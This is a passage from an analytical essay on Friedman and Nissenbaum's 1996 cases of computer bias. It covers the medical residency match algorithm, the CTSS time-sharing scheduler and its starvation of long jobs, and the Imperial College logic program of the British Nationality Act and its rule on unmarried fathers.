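Williams renewed his criticism in *Academic Medicine* in 1995, and student organisations took up the cause. That autumn, the NRMP commissioned Peranson and the economist Alvin Roth to design an algorithm in which applicants propose, and to compare it with the old one.

The designers could not simply swap the roles of applicants and hospitals, because the real match had become more complicated than Gale and Shapley's. Some applicants came as couples. Others wanted a post that began in the second year after graduation and needed a separate first-year post to go with it. In *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, Roth and Peranson describe a method that adds applicants to a tentative matching one at a time. Each new applicant applies down her list until a program accepts her. If she displaces somebody, that person applies down his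 own list, and so on. The computer repairs any instability this causes before it adds the next applicant.

Roth and Peranson then ran both algorithms on the lists that applicants and programs had actually submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996.

| Year | Applicants | Placed differently by the new algorithm | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
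| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 12 | 9 |

Over the five years, the choice of algorithm affected 91 of about 111,000 applicants, or fewer than one in a thousand. In a simple market, none of them could have done worse when applicants proposed. But suppose an applicant moves up from her second choice to her first, which requires an additional first-year post. She may take that post from someone else, who then has to go further down his list.

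The effect on strategy was equally small. Roth and Peranson estimated that, under the old algorithm, at most 22 applicants in any year could have gained by shortening their lists.

The difference is small partly because students tend to agree about which programs are best, and programs about which students are best. If every program ranked the students in the same order and every student ranked the programs in the same order, the highest-ranked students would go to the highest-ranked program, the next group to the next program, and so on. That would be the only stable matching, so both algorithms would produce it.

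The length of applicants' lists also affected how many of them could get different placements in different stable matchings. To isolate this effect, Roth and Peranson simulated simple markets in which preferences were unrelated. When each of 1,000 applicants ranked every position, more than 90 per cent could get different placements. But real applicants rank far fewer positions because they can attend only so many interviews. When each simulated applicant ranked 15 positions in a market of more than 10,000, the share fell below 0.1 per cent, about the same as in the real match. In a market of 100 positions with ten on each list, it was about 2 per cent.

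Roth and Peranson had no proof of this result, but they noted that everyone whose placement differs between stable matchings belongs to a cycle of preferences. In the smallest such cycle, shown in the example with two students, each student wants the post that the other would get if programs proposed. In a longer cycle, each person wants the next person's post, and the last wants the first person's. Such cycles often form when everyone ranks every option, but seldom when each person ranks 15 posts out of many thousands.

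One objection to the reruns was that applicants might already have been shortening their lists strategically, in which case the submitted lists would not show how much the old algorithm had disadvantaged them. In the simulations, Roth and Peranson knew everyone's true preferences, and the effect was still about one in a thousand.

The 1981 example was right about the direction of the bias but didn't show its size, because it used hypothetical preferences that conflicted completely. Anyone who knew the rule could work out whom it favoured, but counting the people affected required the real lists, which the NRMP held. The results of the study were not yet available when Friedman and Nissenbaum published their paper in July 1996. Their definition of bias sets no minimum size, so the old algorithm still counts as biased.

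Even when a change affects few people, it can matter a lot to each of them. After Roth and Peranson circulated their results, many participants in the debate argued that the change would matter a lot to the affected applicants and little to the programs. A program may see hardly any difference between its 7th and 17th candidates, but an applicant has a clear preference between living in Seattle and living in Miami. This argument helped persuade the NRMP's board, which voted in May 1997 to let applicants propose from the 1998 match onwards. The new algorithm is still in use.

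The size of the bias depends as much on the market as on the algorithm. If interviews became so cheap that applicants could rank hundreds of programs, the order of proposals might affect many more people, though the code and the direction of the bias would stay the same.

### Married couples

When the match began, nearly all medical graduates were men, and hardly any graduates were married to each other. *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2013) reports that women made up 8 per cent of graduates in 1967–68, 21 per cent in 1977–78 and 49 per cent in 2008–09. As that share grew, more couples needed two posts in the same area.

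Until 1983, a couple who entered the match together submitted a separate list for each partner and named one of them as the leading member. Friedman and Nissenbaum quote an example from Roth in which a couple's first choice is two particular jobs in Boston and their second is two particular jobs in New York. The algorithm first places the leading member, who gets the Boston job she wanted. It then removes distant jobs from her husband's list and finds him whatever it can near Boston, possibly a job he hardly wants. Both would now rather have the New York pair. If the New York hospitals would also rather have them, the matching is unstable, and the couple and the hospitals would do better to make their own arrangements, as many couples did from the 1970s.

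Friedman and Nissenbaum classify this as emergent bias because the users had changed since the 1950s. That explains well why the original match made no provision for couples. It explains the couples procedure less well, because its designers presumably knew that couples would use it. The procedure failed couples because it treated their joint preference as two separate ones. A couple could not specify that one partner wanted a job in Boston only if the other got one there too. By the reasoning that made the American voting cards a case of technical bias, the couples procedure was technically biased too.

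From 1983, the NRMP let couples rank pairs of posts. This removed the fault in the lists, but Roth proved that a market with couples may have no stable matching.

Suppose, for example, that two hospitals, North and South, have one post each. Ann and Bob will accept only a joint placement, with Ann at North and Bob at South. Carol would take either post but prefers North. North prefers Ann to Carol, and South prefers Carol to Bob.

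- If Ann and Bob have the posts, Carol has none, and South would rather have her than Bob.
- If Carol is at South, North is empty, and she would rather be there.
- If Carol is at North, South is empty. North would rather have Ann, South would gladly take Bob, and the couple want to come.

Every arrangement leads to another, and leaving both posts empty is also unstable because Carol would take either. In a market without couples, a hospital never regrets rejecting an applicant, because it does so only for someone it prefers. With couples, the preferred applicant may withdraw because her partner has lost his post, and the hospital then wants the rejected applicant back.

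Roth and Peranson report that, in practice, the NRMP had found a stable matching every year since at least the mid-1970s. Kojima and colleagues proved that, under conditions that include relatively few couples and relatively short preference lists, the probability that a stable matching exists approaches 1 as a market grows. In their simulations of markets with at least 2,000 places, where the number of couples was the square root of the number of places, a stable matching existed at least 96 per cent of the time.

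Couples no longer seem much less likely than other applicants to find posts. *How the physician residency Match algorithm favors applicants* (Murphy, 2025) quotes an NRMP official who put couples' match rate at 93 to 95 per cent over the previous five years. The rate for final-year students at American medical schools is usually about the same. Neither rate measures how far down their preference lists applicants matched, and a couple may have to give up better individual posts to stay together.

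### Rural hospitals

The remaining charge concerned the distribution of doctors. In a 1981 reply to Williams, which Roth quotes, Sudarshan and Zisook wrote that about 100 hospitals filled every residency post while more than 100 received no applications. They feared that an algorithm favouring students would worsen the shortage in rural areas and inner cities. Friedman and Nissenbaum agreed that rural hospitals had more trouble filling their posts, but did not count this as bias because they attributed it to most students' preference for cities.

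Roth had already proved that in a simple market with strict preferences, the same posts stay empty in every stable matching. The proof compares the matching that results when programs propose with any other stable matching:

1. The first matching is the best one for the programs, so they fill at least as many posts in it as in the other.
2. It is also the worst one for the students. Any student who has a post in it must therefore have one in the other matching too, so the first matching places no more students than the other.
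3. Each filled post has exactly one student in it. The two totals must therefore be equal, and it follows that the same students have posts and the same posts are filled.

Roth (1986) extended the result in *On the Allocation of Residents to Rural Hospitals*, showing that a program that fails to fill all its places in one stable matching receives exactly the same students in every other stable matching. Letting students propose therefore cannot change which doctors a rural hospital receives if it already has vacancies.

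These results may not hold when the match includes couples or linked posts, but they very nearly held in the actual match. When Roth and Peranson switched algorithms, the number of applicants with a post changed in only two of the five years, by one person each time.

The theorem shows that the shortage does not depend on who proposes. To that extent, it refutes Sudarshan and Zisook's fear and supports the 1996 verdict. But it only compares stable matchings for a given set of lists and posts, and a government could change the posts. Agarwal, an economist at MIT, found that financial incentives would improve the quality of residents in rural programs but not increase their number, whereas regulating the number of posts would increase it. Choosing to run a stable match and otherwise leave the market alone therefore lets students' wishes determine where doctors work. Rural patients, who do not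 submit lists, may lose most from this choice.

Whether the outcome is unfair depends on the reasons behind the lists, which the theorem does not cover. Suppose hospitals ranked women below equally qualified men, and some women got no post as a result. In a simple market, those women would get no post in any stable matching, just as the rural posts stay empty in every one. Friedman and Nissenbaum would presumably call this a preexisting bias that the match carried over from the hospitals. They can judge the rural hospitals' case differently only because they think a young doctor may reasonably prefer to live in a city.

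## Sharing one computer's time among many users

Another system in the 1996 paper divided a computer's time among many simultaneous users, a fraction of a second at a time. Friedman and Nissenbaum thought it could be unfair to people with long calculations, although its designers had nothing against them.

In the early 1960s, most large computers ran programs in batches. Corbató, Daggett and Daley complained in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (1962) that a programmer usually needed several hours, if not a whole day, to remove a single error. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they built the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which let several people use one IBM computer, each from a typewriter. The computer ran each person's program in turn for a short slice of time. If the turns came round quickly enough, each user would seem to have a private machine. Walden and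 Van Vleck (2011) commemorated the system's fiftieth anniversary in *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*.

### The multilevel scheduling algorithm

The simplest way to share a computer is round robin, in which every program gets the same short slice in turn. This worked badly on a crowded machine because the memory was small. To switch users, the computer often had to copy one program out to a tape or disc and another one in. With too many users, or programs that were too large, the copying took so much time that service suddenly collapsed for everyone. Corbató wanted service to get worse gradually instead, starting with the people whose programs were large or slow. His multilevel scheduling algorithm has four steps:

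1. The computer puts each new command in one of several queues, numbered from 0. Small programs start in queue 0 and larger ones further back.
2. It runs the program at the head of the first queue that isn't empty. A program in queue 0 gets one basic slice, called a quantum, a program in queue 1 gets two quanta, and a program in queue *k* gets 2ᵏ.
3. A program that finishes or replies to its user leaves the queues. Any other program goes to the end of the next queue, where its slice will be twice as long but it must wait until all the earlier queues are empty.
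4. If a command arrives in an earlier queue, the computer interrupts the program it is running, returns it to the head of its queue and attends to the newcomer.

The slices double so that the computer copies long programs in and out less often. A program's size determines its starting queue so that every program runs for at least as long as the copying takes. The computer therefore spends at least half its time on users' work.

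The algorithm does not require an advance estimate of how long a program will run. Corbató and colleagues wrote that long runs "must in effect prove they are long". Users often don't know how long their programs will take, and Greenberger (1965), in *The Priority Problem*, expected them to underestimate if asked.

### Four jobs, and then a stream of them

Suppose four people submit jobs at the same moment. One job needs 10 seconds of computing and the other three need 1 second each. The table shows how long each job spends waiting, ignoring the time for copying.

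| Rule | Long job's wait (seconds) | Short jobs' waits (seconds) | Mean wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long job first, without interruption | 0 | 10, 11, 12 | 8.25 |
| Round robin with very small slices | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Multilevel, with the long job first in queue 0 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.25 |
| Long job last | 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.5 |

The multilevel row is based on a quantum of 1 second. The long job runs for a second and drops to queue 1, and the other jobs run before it continues. The algorithm achieves most of the possible saving without predicting how much time each job needs.

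Running the long job last makes its owner wait 3 seconds and saves the other three people 10 seconds each. More generally, if a job of length L is just ahead of a shorter one of length s, swapping them delays the longer job by s and brings the shorter one forward by L, so the total wait falls by L − s. Repeating such swaps sorts the jobs from shortest to longest, which gives the lowest possible mean wait for jobs that arrive together.

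The long job loses only 3 seconds here because no more short jobs arrive. Suppose short jobs keep arriving and take up a fraction ρ of the computer's time. The long job can use only the remaining 1 − ρ, so it needs about 10/(1 − ρ) seconds to finish. That is 20 seconds if ρ is 0.5 and 100 seconds if ρ is 0.9. If a new one-second job arrives every second, ρ is 1 and the long job waits indefinitely, which engineers call starvation.

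Corbató and colleagues foresaw the problem, writing that programs beyond some level might not run at all because of the users ahead of them. No scheduling rule lets an overloaded computer finish all its work, but the rule affects whose jobs go unfinished. Coffman and Kleinrock's *Computer scheduling methods and their countermeasures* (1968) gave the example of a machine on which jobs of less than five minutes have a finite expected wait and longer jobs have an infinite one. They noted that under first come, first served, overload makes the expected wait infinite for everybody.

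### Stopping a job and starting it again

Friedman and Nissenbaum report a workaround that Corbató described to them. Users stopped and restarted their long jobs, so that the computer treated them as new commands and moved them forward.

Saltzer's *CTSS Technical Notes* gives the rule that made this trick possible. When a user returned to the queues, the algorithm assigned a new priority and ignored how long the program had already run. A user could halt a program without losing its contents, so stopping it did not necessarily mean starting the calculation again. But the new priority still depended on the program's size, so the trick must have helped small, long-running programs more than large ones.

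Coffman and Kleinrock describe other ways to do the same thing. A user could split one job into many small ones, or make a program send unnecessary messages to a typewriter so that it seemed interactive. They conclude that such schedulers favour clever users. If everyone with a long job restarted it after each slice, the algorithm would become close to round robin. If only some people did so, the others would wait even longer, including anyone who didn't know the trick or couldn't stay at the typewriter to perform it.

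### The argument for technical bias

According to "Bias in Computer Systems", the algorithm is biased because it systematically disadvantages users with long jobs when the computer is busy, and because it departs from first come, first served, a widely accepted way to share something scarce fairly. The paper classifies the bias as technical because it came from an attempt to share one processor rather than from earlier prejudice against these users.

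The last point needs qualification, because the disadvantage was deliberate. Corbató and colleagues said openly that they wanted to help people interact with computers and correct their programs, work that mostly takes short bursts of computing. They also decided that large and long-running programs would be the first to get worse service when the machine was full. Greenberger suggested that time-sharing could be seen as a way to give a "privileged class of user" immediate answers at any time.

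The 30-minute penalty in the airline example was intentional too, which was a reason to call it preexisting bias. But an airline that penalised its competitors' flights was working against the customers who relied on the list. The MIT designers wanted to make a scarce machine more useful to its users as a whole, though as programmers they presumably also benefited from faster debugging. Their preference for interactive work is an embedded value, but it would make the bias preexisting only if it was itself unfair, and nothing in their paper suggests contempt for long calculations.

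The number of users a computer could serve also depended on its hardware. Corbató and colleagues estimated that the IBM 7090 with its disc could serve four users with programs of the maximum size, and that a trivial reply might take 32 seconds in the worst case. With fast magnetic drums like those in the Sabre reservation system, it could have given 120 users the same response times. The drums would have reduced the time lost to copying but not made the processor faster, so people with long jobs would still have competed with everyone else for its time.

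### Whether first come, first served is the fair rule

The claim that the algorithm is unfair depends on treating first come, first served as the standard. Greenberger pointed out that this rule is also a preference, since it favours whoever has waited longest. John and Millum, in *First Come, First Served?*, argue that waiting time has no moral significance in itself, though they accept a duty not to cut the line where a sufficiently just queue exists. At MIT, however, a newcomer who overtook a long job was following the system's own rule. A critic would therefore have to show that the rule was unjust, not just that it departed from first come, first served.

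Keeping waits short for most people seems a reasonable basis for a different rule. Few shoppers, for example, object to a supermarket checkout for small orders. Serving short jobs first can also be defended as fair, regardless of its effect on the average wait.

Raz, Levy and Avi-Itzhak (2008), in *Class Treatment in Queueing Systems*, start from the principle that everyone present deserves an equal share of the service at each moment. They measure how well a rule treats someone as the service that person received minus the service they deserved. Suppose a 10-second job and a 1-second job arrive together, and the long one goes first. For those 10 seconds, each job deserves half the computer's time. The long job receives 10 seconds of service when it deserved 5, so it ends up 5 seconds ahead and the short job 5 seconds behind. If the short job goes first, it ends up half a second ahead and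 the long job half a second behind, so the unequal treatment is a tenth as large.

They also prove that any rule treats longer jobs better than shorter ones, by this measure, if it ignores the length of jobs and never interrupts one that has started. First come, first served is such a rule, so it favours users with long jobs, whom the 1996 paper presents as the victims of departing from it. In many but not all of their numerical examples, giving priority to short jobs was fairer overall than first come, first served.

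This is a good reply to the paper's premise, but it does not justify starvation. If a ten-second job waits while a new one-second job arrives and runs every second, two jobs are always present and each deserves half the computer. After a minute, the long job deserved 30 seconds and has received none. By the same measure that supports letting short jobs go first, the long job is treated worse and worse as long as short jobs keep arriving.

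The argument from average waits has its own weakness, because it assumes that a second of delay matters equally to everyone. Greenberger discusses a rule without this assumption. It gives each job an expected length t and a penalty c for each second its owner waits, and serves the job with the highest c/t first. If c is the same for every job, the shortest goes first. But if the penalty is 20 for a 10-second job and 1 for a 1-second job, the long job goes first, because 20/10 is greater than 1/1. Greenberger contrasts a researcher who runs lengthy statistical analyses one right after another with a casual user who makes a minor edit every quarter of an hour. The multilevel algorithm favours the casual user, whose need for a quick reply may be much weaker.

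### Who the long jobs belong to

The 1996 definition of bias concerns discrimination against people, while the algorithm ranks jobs. Ranking jobs could amount to discriminating against people, depending on whether the same people always have the long jobs.

Allon and Hanany (2012), in *Cutting in Line*, modelled queues of customers who are alike at the outset but sometimes have a quick or urgent request. If the customers meet only once, they can sustain only first come, first served. If they meet repeatedly and are patient enough, they can sustain a norm that lets quick requests go first, because each of them will benefit from it on another day. Some of MIT's users were probably in this position. A programmer who might need dozens of short runs to correct a program and then one long run to get the results could accept the algorithm out of self-interest.

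A physicist who ran only long calculations would have no such reason. Her jobs would wait behind short ones every day, and she couldn't change this without changing her research or using the restart trick. The definition covers individuals as well as groups, so it can apply to people like her, who are not a social group in the way an ethnic minority is and may share only their workload. The patients at the end of an organ database have little in common either. The disadvantage is systematic if it keeps falling on the same people. Whether it is fair then depends on whether the length of their jobs justifies making them wait, and for how long.

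A 3-second delay that saves three other people 10 seconds each is easy to justify to the physicist, but an indefinite wait is much harder to justify, particularly when it is easy to prevent. By 1965, CTSS had a safeguard that the 1996 paper does not mention. According to Saltzer, it moved a program forward one queue if the program had waited for a set time, typically 60 seconds, without running. A program stuck behind a constant stream of short commands could therefore reach the front, although after one slice it would drop back and begin to wait again. The operators could also guarantee a percentage of the computer's time to background batch jobs. Multics, the successor to CTSS, introduced a scheduler in 1975 that gave set percentages to groups of users, according to the Multicians website.

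An efficient rule can therefore be unfair to the users whose jobs it delays, even if nobody meant to harm them and most users are better off. The case against the multilevel algorithm is strong for the version published in 1962, which set no limit on how long a job could wait. It is weaker for CTSS as Saltzer describes it, where long jobs ran slowly but kept making progress.

The same conflict has returned in computers that run language models, where the length of a reply is again unknown in advance. *Justitia* (2025) reports that common serving software handles requests first come, first served, while one alternative, FastServe, uses multilevel queues. According to *Cascade* (2026), serving the shortest requests first minimises the number that miss their time limits but starves requests with a lot of text, such as those from coding agents. A single success rate for the whole system hides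 this. If 95 of every 100 requests are short and succeed, the rate is 95 per cent even if every long request fails.

Starvation still depends on the load. In an experiment in *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a tenth of the requests were long and the computers were about 99 per cent busy, but none of the schedulers made long requests wait longer and longer during the run. For busier periods, *Chimera* (2026) proposes a remedy much like Saltzer's rule. Its scheduler counts how often it has passed over each request and temporarily moves a request to the front once its count exceeds a limit.

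## The British Nationality Act written as a program

In 1983, a group at Imperial College London began turning the British Nationality Act 1981 into a program that could work out whether someone was a British citizen. The group took its rules from Parliament, whereas the MIT designers had made up their own rule about whose job should wait. Friedman and Nissenbaum found the program biased partly because it copied the Act accurately.

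Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, say they chose this Act because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and so new that it had no case law. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in July and August 1983 without a lawyer's help. By December, a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory could run about 150 of the rules, which covered the ways of acquiring citizenship. The team estimated that the complete Act would take about 500 rules.

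### The rule for citizenship by birth

Each rule has the form "A if B and C". The group ran the rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. To establish A, Prolog tries to establish B and then C, either of which may be the conclusion of another rule. It works backwards until it reaches plain facts, such as a date of birth, and prompts the user for any it lacks. The user can type "why" to see the reason for a question, or "how" to see the steps that led to an answer.

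Parliament's main rule on birth is section 1(1) of the *British Nationality Act 1981*, which came into force on 1 January 1983. In simplified form, the program's version is:

```
a child is a British citizen if
    the child's birthplace is in the UK
    and the birth took place in 1983 or later
    and the child has a parent who, on that day,
        was either British or settled in the UK
```

"Settled" means, roughly, living in the country with no time limit on the stay. The program also needs to know who counts as a parent, and at first any mother or father did. But section 50(9) made a woman the mother of every child she bore, and a man the father only of his legitimate children. This takes one more condition:

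```
a woman is a parent of a child if
    she is the child's mother

a man is a parent of a child if
    he is the child's father
    and the child is legitimate
```

Sergot and colleagues call this a minor adjustment. Section 47 was harder to program. It made a child legitimate if the parents married after the birth, so a man could become a father, in the Act's sense, when he married. The programmers therefore had to change every rule that mentioned parents to specify the date on which someone was a parent.

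### Two families

Suppose two unmarried couples each have a baby in Leeds in 1985. Helen is British, and her partner Paulo is in the country on a student visa. Martin is British, and his partner Rosa is on a student visa.

| Condition | Helen and Paulo's baby | Martin and Rosa's baby |
|---|---|---|
| Birth in the UK in 1983 or later | Yes | Yes |
| Mother counts as a parent | Yes | Yes |
| Mother is British or settled | Yes | No |
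| Father counts as a parent | No | No |
| Result | British citizen | Not a citizen |

Neither man counts as a parent. That makes no difference to Helen and Paulo's baby, who is British through Helen. Martin's citizenship would have been enough to make his baby British if he had counted as a parent.

The outcome would have been different if Martin and Rosa had married before the birth, or if Rosa had been settled. If they married afterwards, section 47 would normally make the child a citizen from the date of the wedding. Otherwise the child could apply for registration after the age of ten if it had spent nearly all of those years in the country. The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for nationality, could also choose to register the child earlier.

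### A faithful copy of an unfair rule

Friedman and Nissenbaum conclude that the Act was biased against unmarried British men and their children. To the extent that the program represented the Act accurately, it contained the same bias, which they classify as preexisting and societal.

Under section 50(9), an unmarried man who could prove beyond doubt that a child was his was still not the father. Such rules are usually defended on the ground that a child's mother is certain and the father is not, but this doubt is a reason to ask for proof, not to disregard it. In *R (Johnson) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2016), the UK Supreme Court noted that the European Court of Human Rights had rejected this defence in a case from Malta, where scientific evidence had already established who the father was. The rule also penalised children for something they could not control, which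 makes it a strong candidate for the "unreasonable or inappropriate" grounds in the 1996 definition.

It is less clear that the program was unfair, because that depends on how people used it. An official who used it to decide cases would have been applying the discrimination. An adviser who ran it for Martin and Rosa before the birth would have helped them, since they still had time to marry. Removing the legitimacy condition would not have helped, because they would then have got the answer that their baby was British, and might have discovered the mistake only when they applied for a passport. Programmers can usually remove a client's prejudice from a loan program without making it less accurate, but only Parliament could remove this bias without making the program's answers wrong.

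### Users without a lawyer, and a program without updates

Friedman and Nissenbaum also describe two emergent biases. One would arise if people without legal training used the program, for example in an immigration advice centre with no lawyer. They might accept its answers at face value and so serve the government's interests better than their clients'. A volunteer might simply pass on the unfavourable result for Martin and Rosa's baby, whereas a lawyer would start to look for another route, such as marriage or registration.

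The other bias would arise if courts reinterpreted the Act and nobody updated the program. The program would then disadvantage the people the new decisions should have helped. The Act was translated in a summer when it had no case law, so any later decisions the program omitted would make it less complete.

Both biases depend on somebody using the program. Sergot and colleagues write that it was "never our intention" to develop it into a fully functional system, and that they had tried it on only a limited number of real and imaginary people. Friedman and Nissenbaum find this hard to take entirely seriously. They point out that the same article presents the translation as a way to determine the consequences of the Act mechanically and groups the work with other legal expert systems.

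Other evidence supports their doubt. Sergot and colleagues thought that knowledge in this form would be easy for "naive users" to understand, and their colleagues later wrote similar programs for immigration law, industrial grants and a company's pension scheme. Routen and Bench-Capon (1991), in *Hierarchical formalizations*, still regarded logic as a straightforward way to build legal systems of this kind. But the Imperial group had put little effort into the order of the program's questions, and by 1986 it had not moved the full set of rules to a larger computer. When the group showed the program to Home Office officials in January 1984, the officials pointed out that it might help people draft laws, a different use from advising families.

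The doubt is therefore reasonable as a judgement of the group's hopes. But the article reports only tests and demonstrations, and Friedman and Nissenbaum treat bias as a property of systems in use. By that standard, the two emergent biases are predictions about what would happen if an advice centre adopted the program.

### Leith's objection

Philip Leith, of Queen's University Belfast, made a more basic criticism in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986). He argued that clear legal rules are a fiction. Lawyers can read the same text in different ways, its exceptions are not all written down, and judges have discretion. A program built only from the written rules therefore misrepresents what law is.

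Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, returned to the argument with evidence from interviews that he and John Morison had conducted. Barristers told them that they valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of the law, and one thought that nearly every case depended on the judge. Leith asked readers to imagine two opponents in court, each waving a printout naming him the winner.

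The Imperial group had partly answered this criticism in advance by stating in its article that it did not attempt to simulate legal reasoning, only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases. Robert Kowalski, a co-author, responded to the controversy in *The Guardian* in April 1987. According to Leith, Marek Sergot wrote in 2002 that Leith had been wrong on most or all counts. Leith thought the group had been more ambitious than it later admitted, and he quoted Kowalski's 1980 claim that logic was the only language suitable for representing information.

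The families from Leeds do little to support Leith's argument, because section 50(9) left little to interpret. When the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a man born in 1985 to an unmarried British father, it took for granted that he had not become a citizen under the law at the time. Many questions about nationality are similarly clear and never reach a judge.

Leith's argument is stronger where the text is less clear. Sergot and colleagues found fewer ambiguities than they expected, and they usually thought the intended meaning was easy to identify. But the translator had no legal help, and a barrister paid to look for second meanings might well have found some.

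He is also right that the written rules can leave out what a family most needs to know. From 1987, the Home Secretary's policy was to register children who lived in the UK and could prove that their unmarried father was British, provided that those aged 16 or over were of good character. The Act did not mention this policy and only allowed him to register a child if he thought fit. Martin and Rosa could have learned from a program that followed the Act that their child's registration depended on the Home Secretary's approval, but not that he would normally give it. Friedman and Nissenbaum feared that new case law would create the same kind of gap, and this one appeared within four years of the translation.

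### Good character and abandoned babies

The program resembles one of Friedman and Nissenbaum's examples of technical bias, a legal expert system that harms defendants by formalizing human constructs. But they don't report any technical bias in the program, perhaps because of how it handled vague terms.

The Act uses phrases such as "good character" without defining them. The programmers could have replaced these phrases with rules of thumb drawn from earlier cases, but chose not to. Instead, the program assumes that a vague condition is met and states that assumption in its answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Defining good character as having no criminal convictions would have been a clear case of technical bias, because the program would have failed anyone with a single old conviction for shoplifting, whatever they had done since.

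Leaving the question open avoids this problem but requires the user to decide the answer. A 2022 review of the program by COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, pointed out that only courts and tribunals can authoritatively settle what such terms mean, so a user's own interpretation may be wrong. An immigration lawyer would know this, but a volunteer might guess at the meaning. The difficulty of formalizing "good character" remains, but it now causes harm only when the user lacks expertise, which Friedman and Nissenbaum classify as emergent bias.

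The program came closer to a technical bias in its treatment of abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a British or settled parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog has no direct way to state that something is false. It treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. This works well for exceptions, because a person whom nobody can show to be an exception probably isn't one. But it gives the wrong result for a baby whose parents are unknown:

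1. The program tries to prove that the baby has a British or settled parent, and fails because it has no information about either parent.
2. It therefore concludes that the baby has no such parent.
3. It treats this conclusion as showing "the contrary", and so does not grant citizenship.

Parliament intended the opposite. A limitation of the programming language would have caused the mistake, which would have affected every baby whose parents remained unknown, even though nobody involved had anything against such babies. Sergot and colleagues noticed it and changed the rule so that the program considers whether the parents qualify only after the user has identified both of them. They admit this was not entirely satisfactory, but it protected the babies the first version would have excluded.

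They also noticed a gap in the Act. If someone later identified the parents and neither had qualified, the baby's citizenship would have to lapse, but the Act made no provision for this. So the translation revealed flaws in the law, as the group had hoped. But they did not comment on the unfairness of section 50(9), which was easy to express in logic.

### How the law changed

The rule on unmarried fathers drew official criticism before the Act came into force. In 1982 the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, concluded that children of unmarried parents should be entitled to citizenship on the same terms as other children. It did not draft a clause for this because citizenship is a matter for the whole United Kingdom. An Act of 1987 removed most distinctions based on whether a child's parents were married from family law in England and Wales, but did not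 change how older statutes such as the Nationality Act defined a father.

Parliament replaced section 50(9) through the *Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002*. Under the new definition, the father is normally the mother's husband or, if she has none, a man who can prove paternity. The *British Nationality (Proof of Paternity) Regulations 2006* set out what counts as proof, such as a birth certificate that names him. The change applied only to children born on or after 1 July 2006, when it took effect. A child of Martin and Rosa born on 30 June 2006 would not have been a citizen at birth, but one born the next day would have been, if Martin had the required proof. A program that followed the current law would therefore need the child's date of birth to determine who counted as the father.

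In 2014 Parliament gave people born too early for the new rule a right to register as citizens, but only if they were of good character. This condition affected the appellant in the *Johnson* case. He was born in Jamaica in 1985 to a Jamaican mother and a British father who never married, and had lived in Britain since he was four. After he received a nine-year sentence for manslaughter, the Home Office tried to deport him. If his parents had been married, he would have been a citizen from birth and could not have been deported for any crime.

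The Supreme Court allowed his appeal. It accepted that people in his position could reasonably be expected to apply for citizenship, but did not accept that they should have to pass a character test that the children of married parents never faced. It declared the test incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, and a government order removed it for this group in 2019.

The new definition can still exclude a British father if the mother is married to someone else, because her husband counts as the father. 1 Pump Court's *R(K) v SSHD [2018] EWHC 1834 (Admin)* describes a challenge by a girl known as K, whom one of the chambers' barristers represented. The Home Office had refused to recognise her British biological father as her father under the Act.

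## From classifying bias to value sensitive design

"Bias in Computer Systems" addresses its advice mainly to designers, although Parliament eventually changed the rule about unmarried fathers and regulators tried to restrain the airlines. Friedman and Nissenbaum want designers to diagnose bias in existing systems and avoid it in new ones, and they suggest different precautions for each kind of bias.

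### What designers can do

To limit preexisting bias, designers should consider it while negotiating the specification with the client. They need to know about unfairness in society, because any prejudices in the specification will not be labelled. Some precautions are simple, such as letting left-handed people rearrange the screen, or varying brightness as well as hue in a chart so that colour-blind people can read it. Field tests should also include people whom designers might otherwise overlook.

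To avoid technical bias, designers have to picture the system in use, down to details such as the order of a list. Random order gives every entry the same chance of coming first but loses the convenience of alphabetical order. The paper leaves designers to weigh convenience against fairness in each case.

Emergent bias is harder to prevent, since nobody can foresee every use. Friedman and Nissenbaum ask designers to plan for a reasonable range of users and to state clearly which users the system does not suit. If the Imperial College program had gone on sale, for example, it could have carried a warning that only people with legal training should rely on it. Friedman and Nissenbaum also expect the people who maintain a system to respond when its users change, and they praise the NRMP for revising its treatment of couples. That revision came years after couples had begun making their own arrangements,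 so such revisions can come too late for the first people who need them.

A client who wants the bias, as American Airlines did, can reject all this advice. Friedman and Nissenbaum think designers can resist such a client only if their profession supports them. They therefore propose that freedom from bias should count as a measure of a system's quality, alongside reliability, accuracy and efficiency. An engineer who refuses to release an unreliable program can appeal to a standard that the client also accepts, and they want an engineer who refuses to release an unfair program to be able to do the same. They concede that complete freedom from bias may be impossible, and ask that systems be reasonably free of it.

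The comparison with reliability is useful but imperfect. People with very different politics can agree on how often a program crashes but may disagree about whether it is unfair. The client also has less reason to care about bias. A bank suffers when its software is unreliable, but biased software mostly harms the applicants who are rejected.

### Boys, girls and students

Friedman and Nissenbaum cite an experiment that shows how a designer who reads the specification carefully can still miss a bias. In *Sex Bias in Educational Software*, Huff and Cooper (1987) asked 43 educators with programming experience to design software, some for boys, some for girls, and the rest simply for students.

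*Good Computing*, a draft textbook (Huff, Frey and Cruz-Cruz, 2004), describes the task in more detail. The software was meant to teach seventh-grade pupils, about 12 years old, to use commas. Each designer chose a theme and a way for the child to interact with the program. The designs for boys looked like games, with competition and time pressure. In a typical one, the child fired commas into sentences from a "comma cannon". A typical design for girls was a simple drill. The designs for students looked just like those for boys, although 80 per cent of their designers were women.

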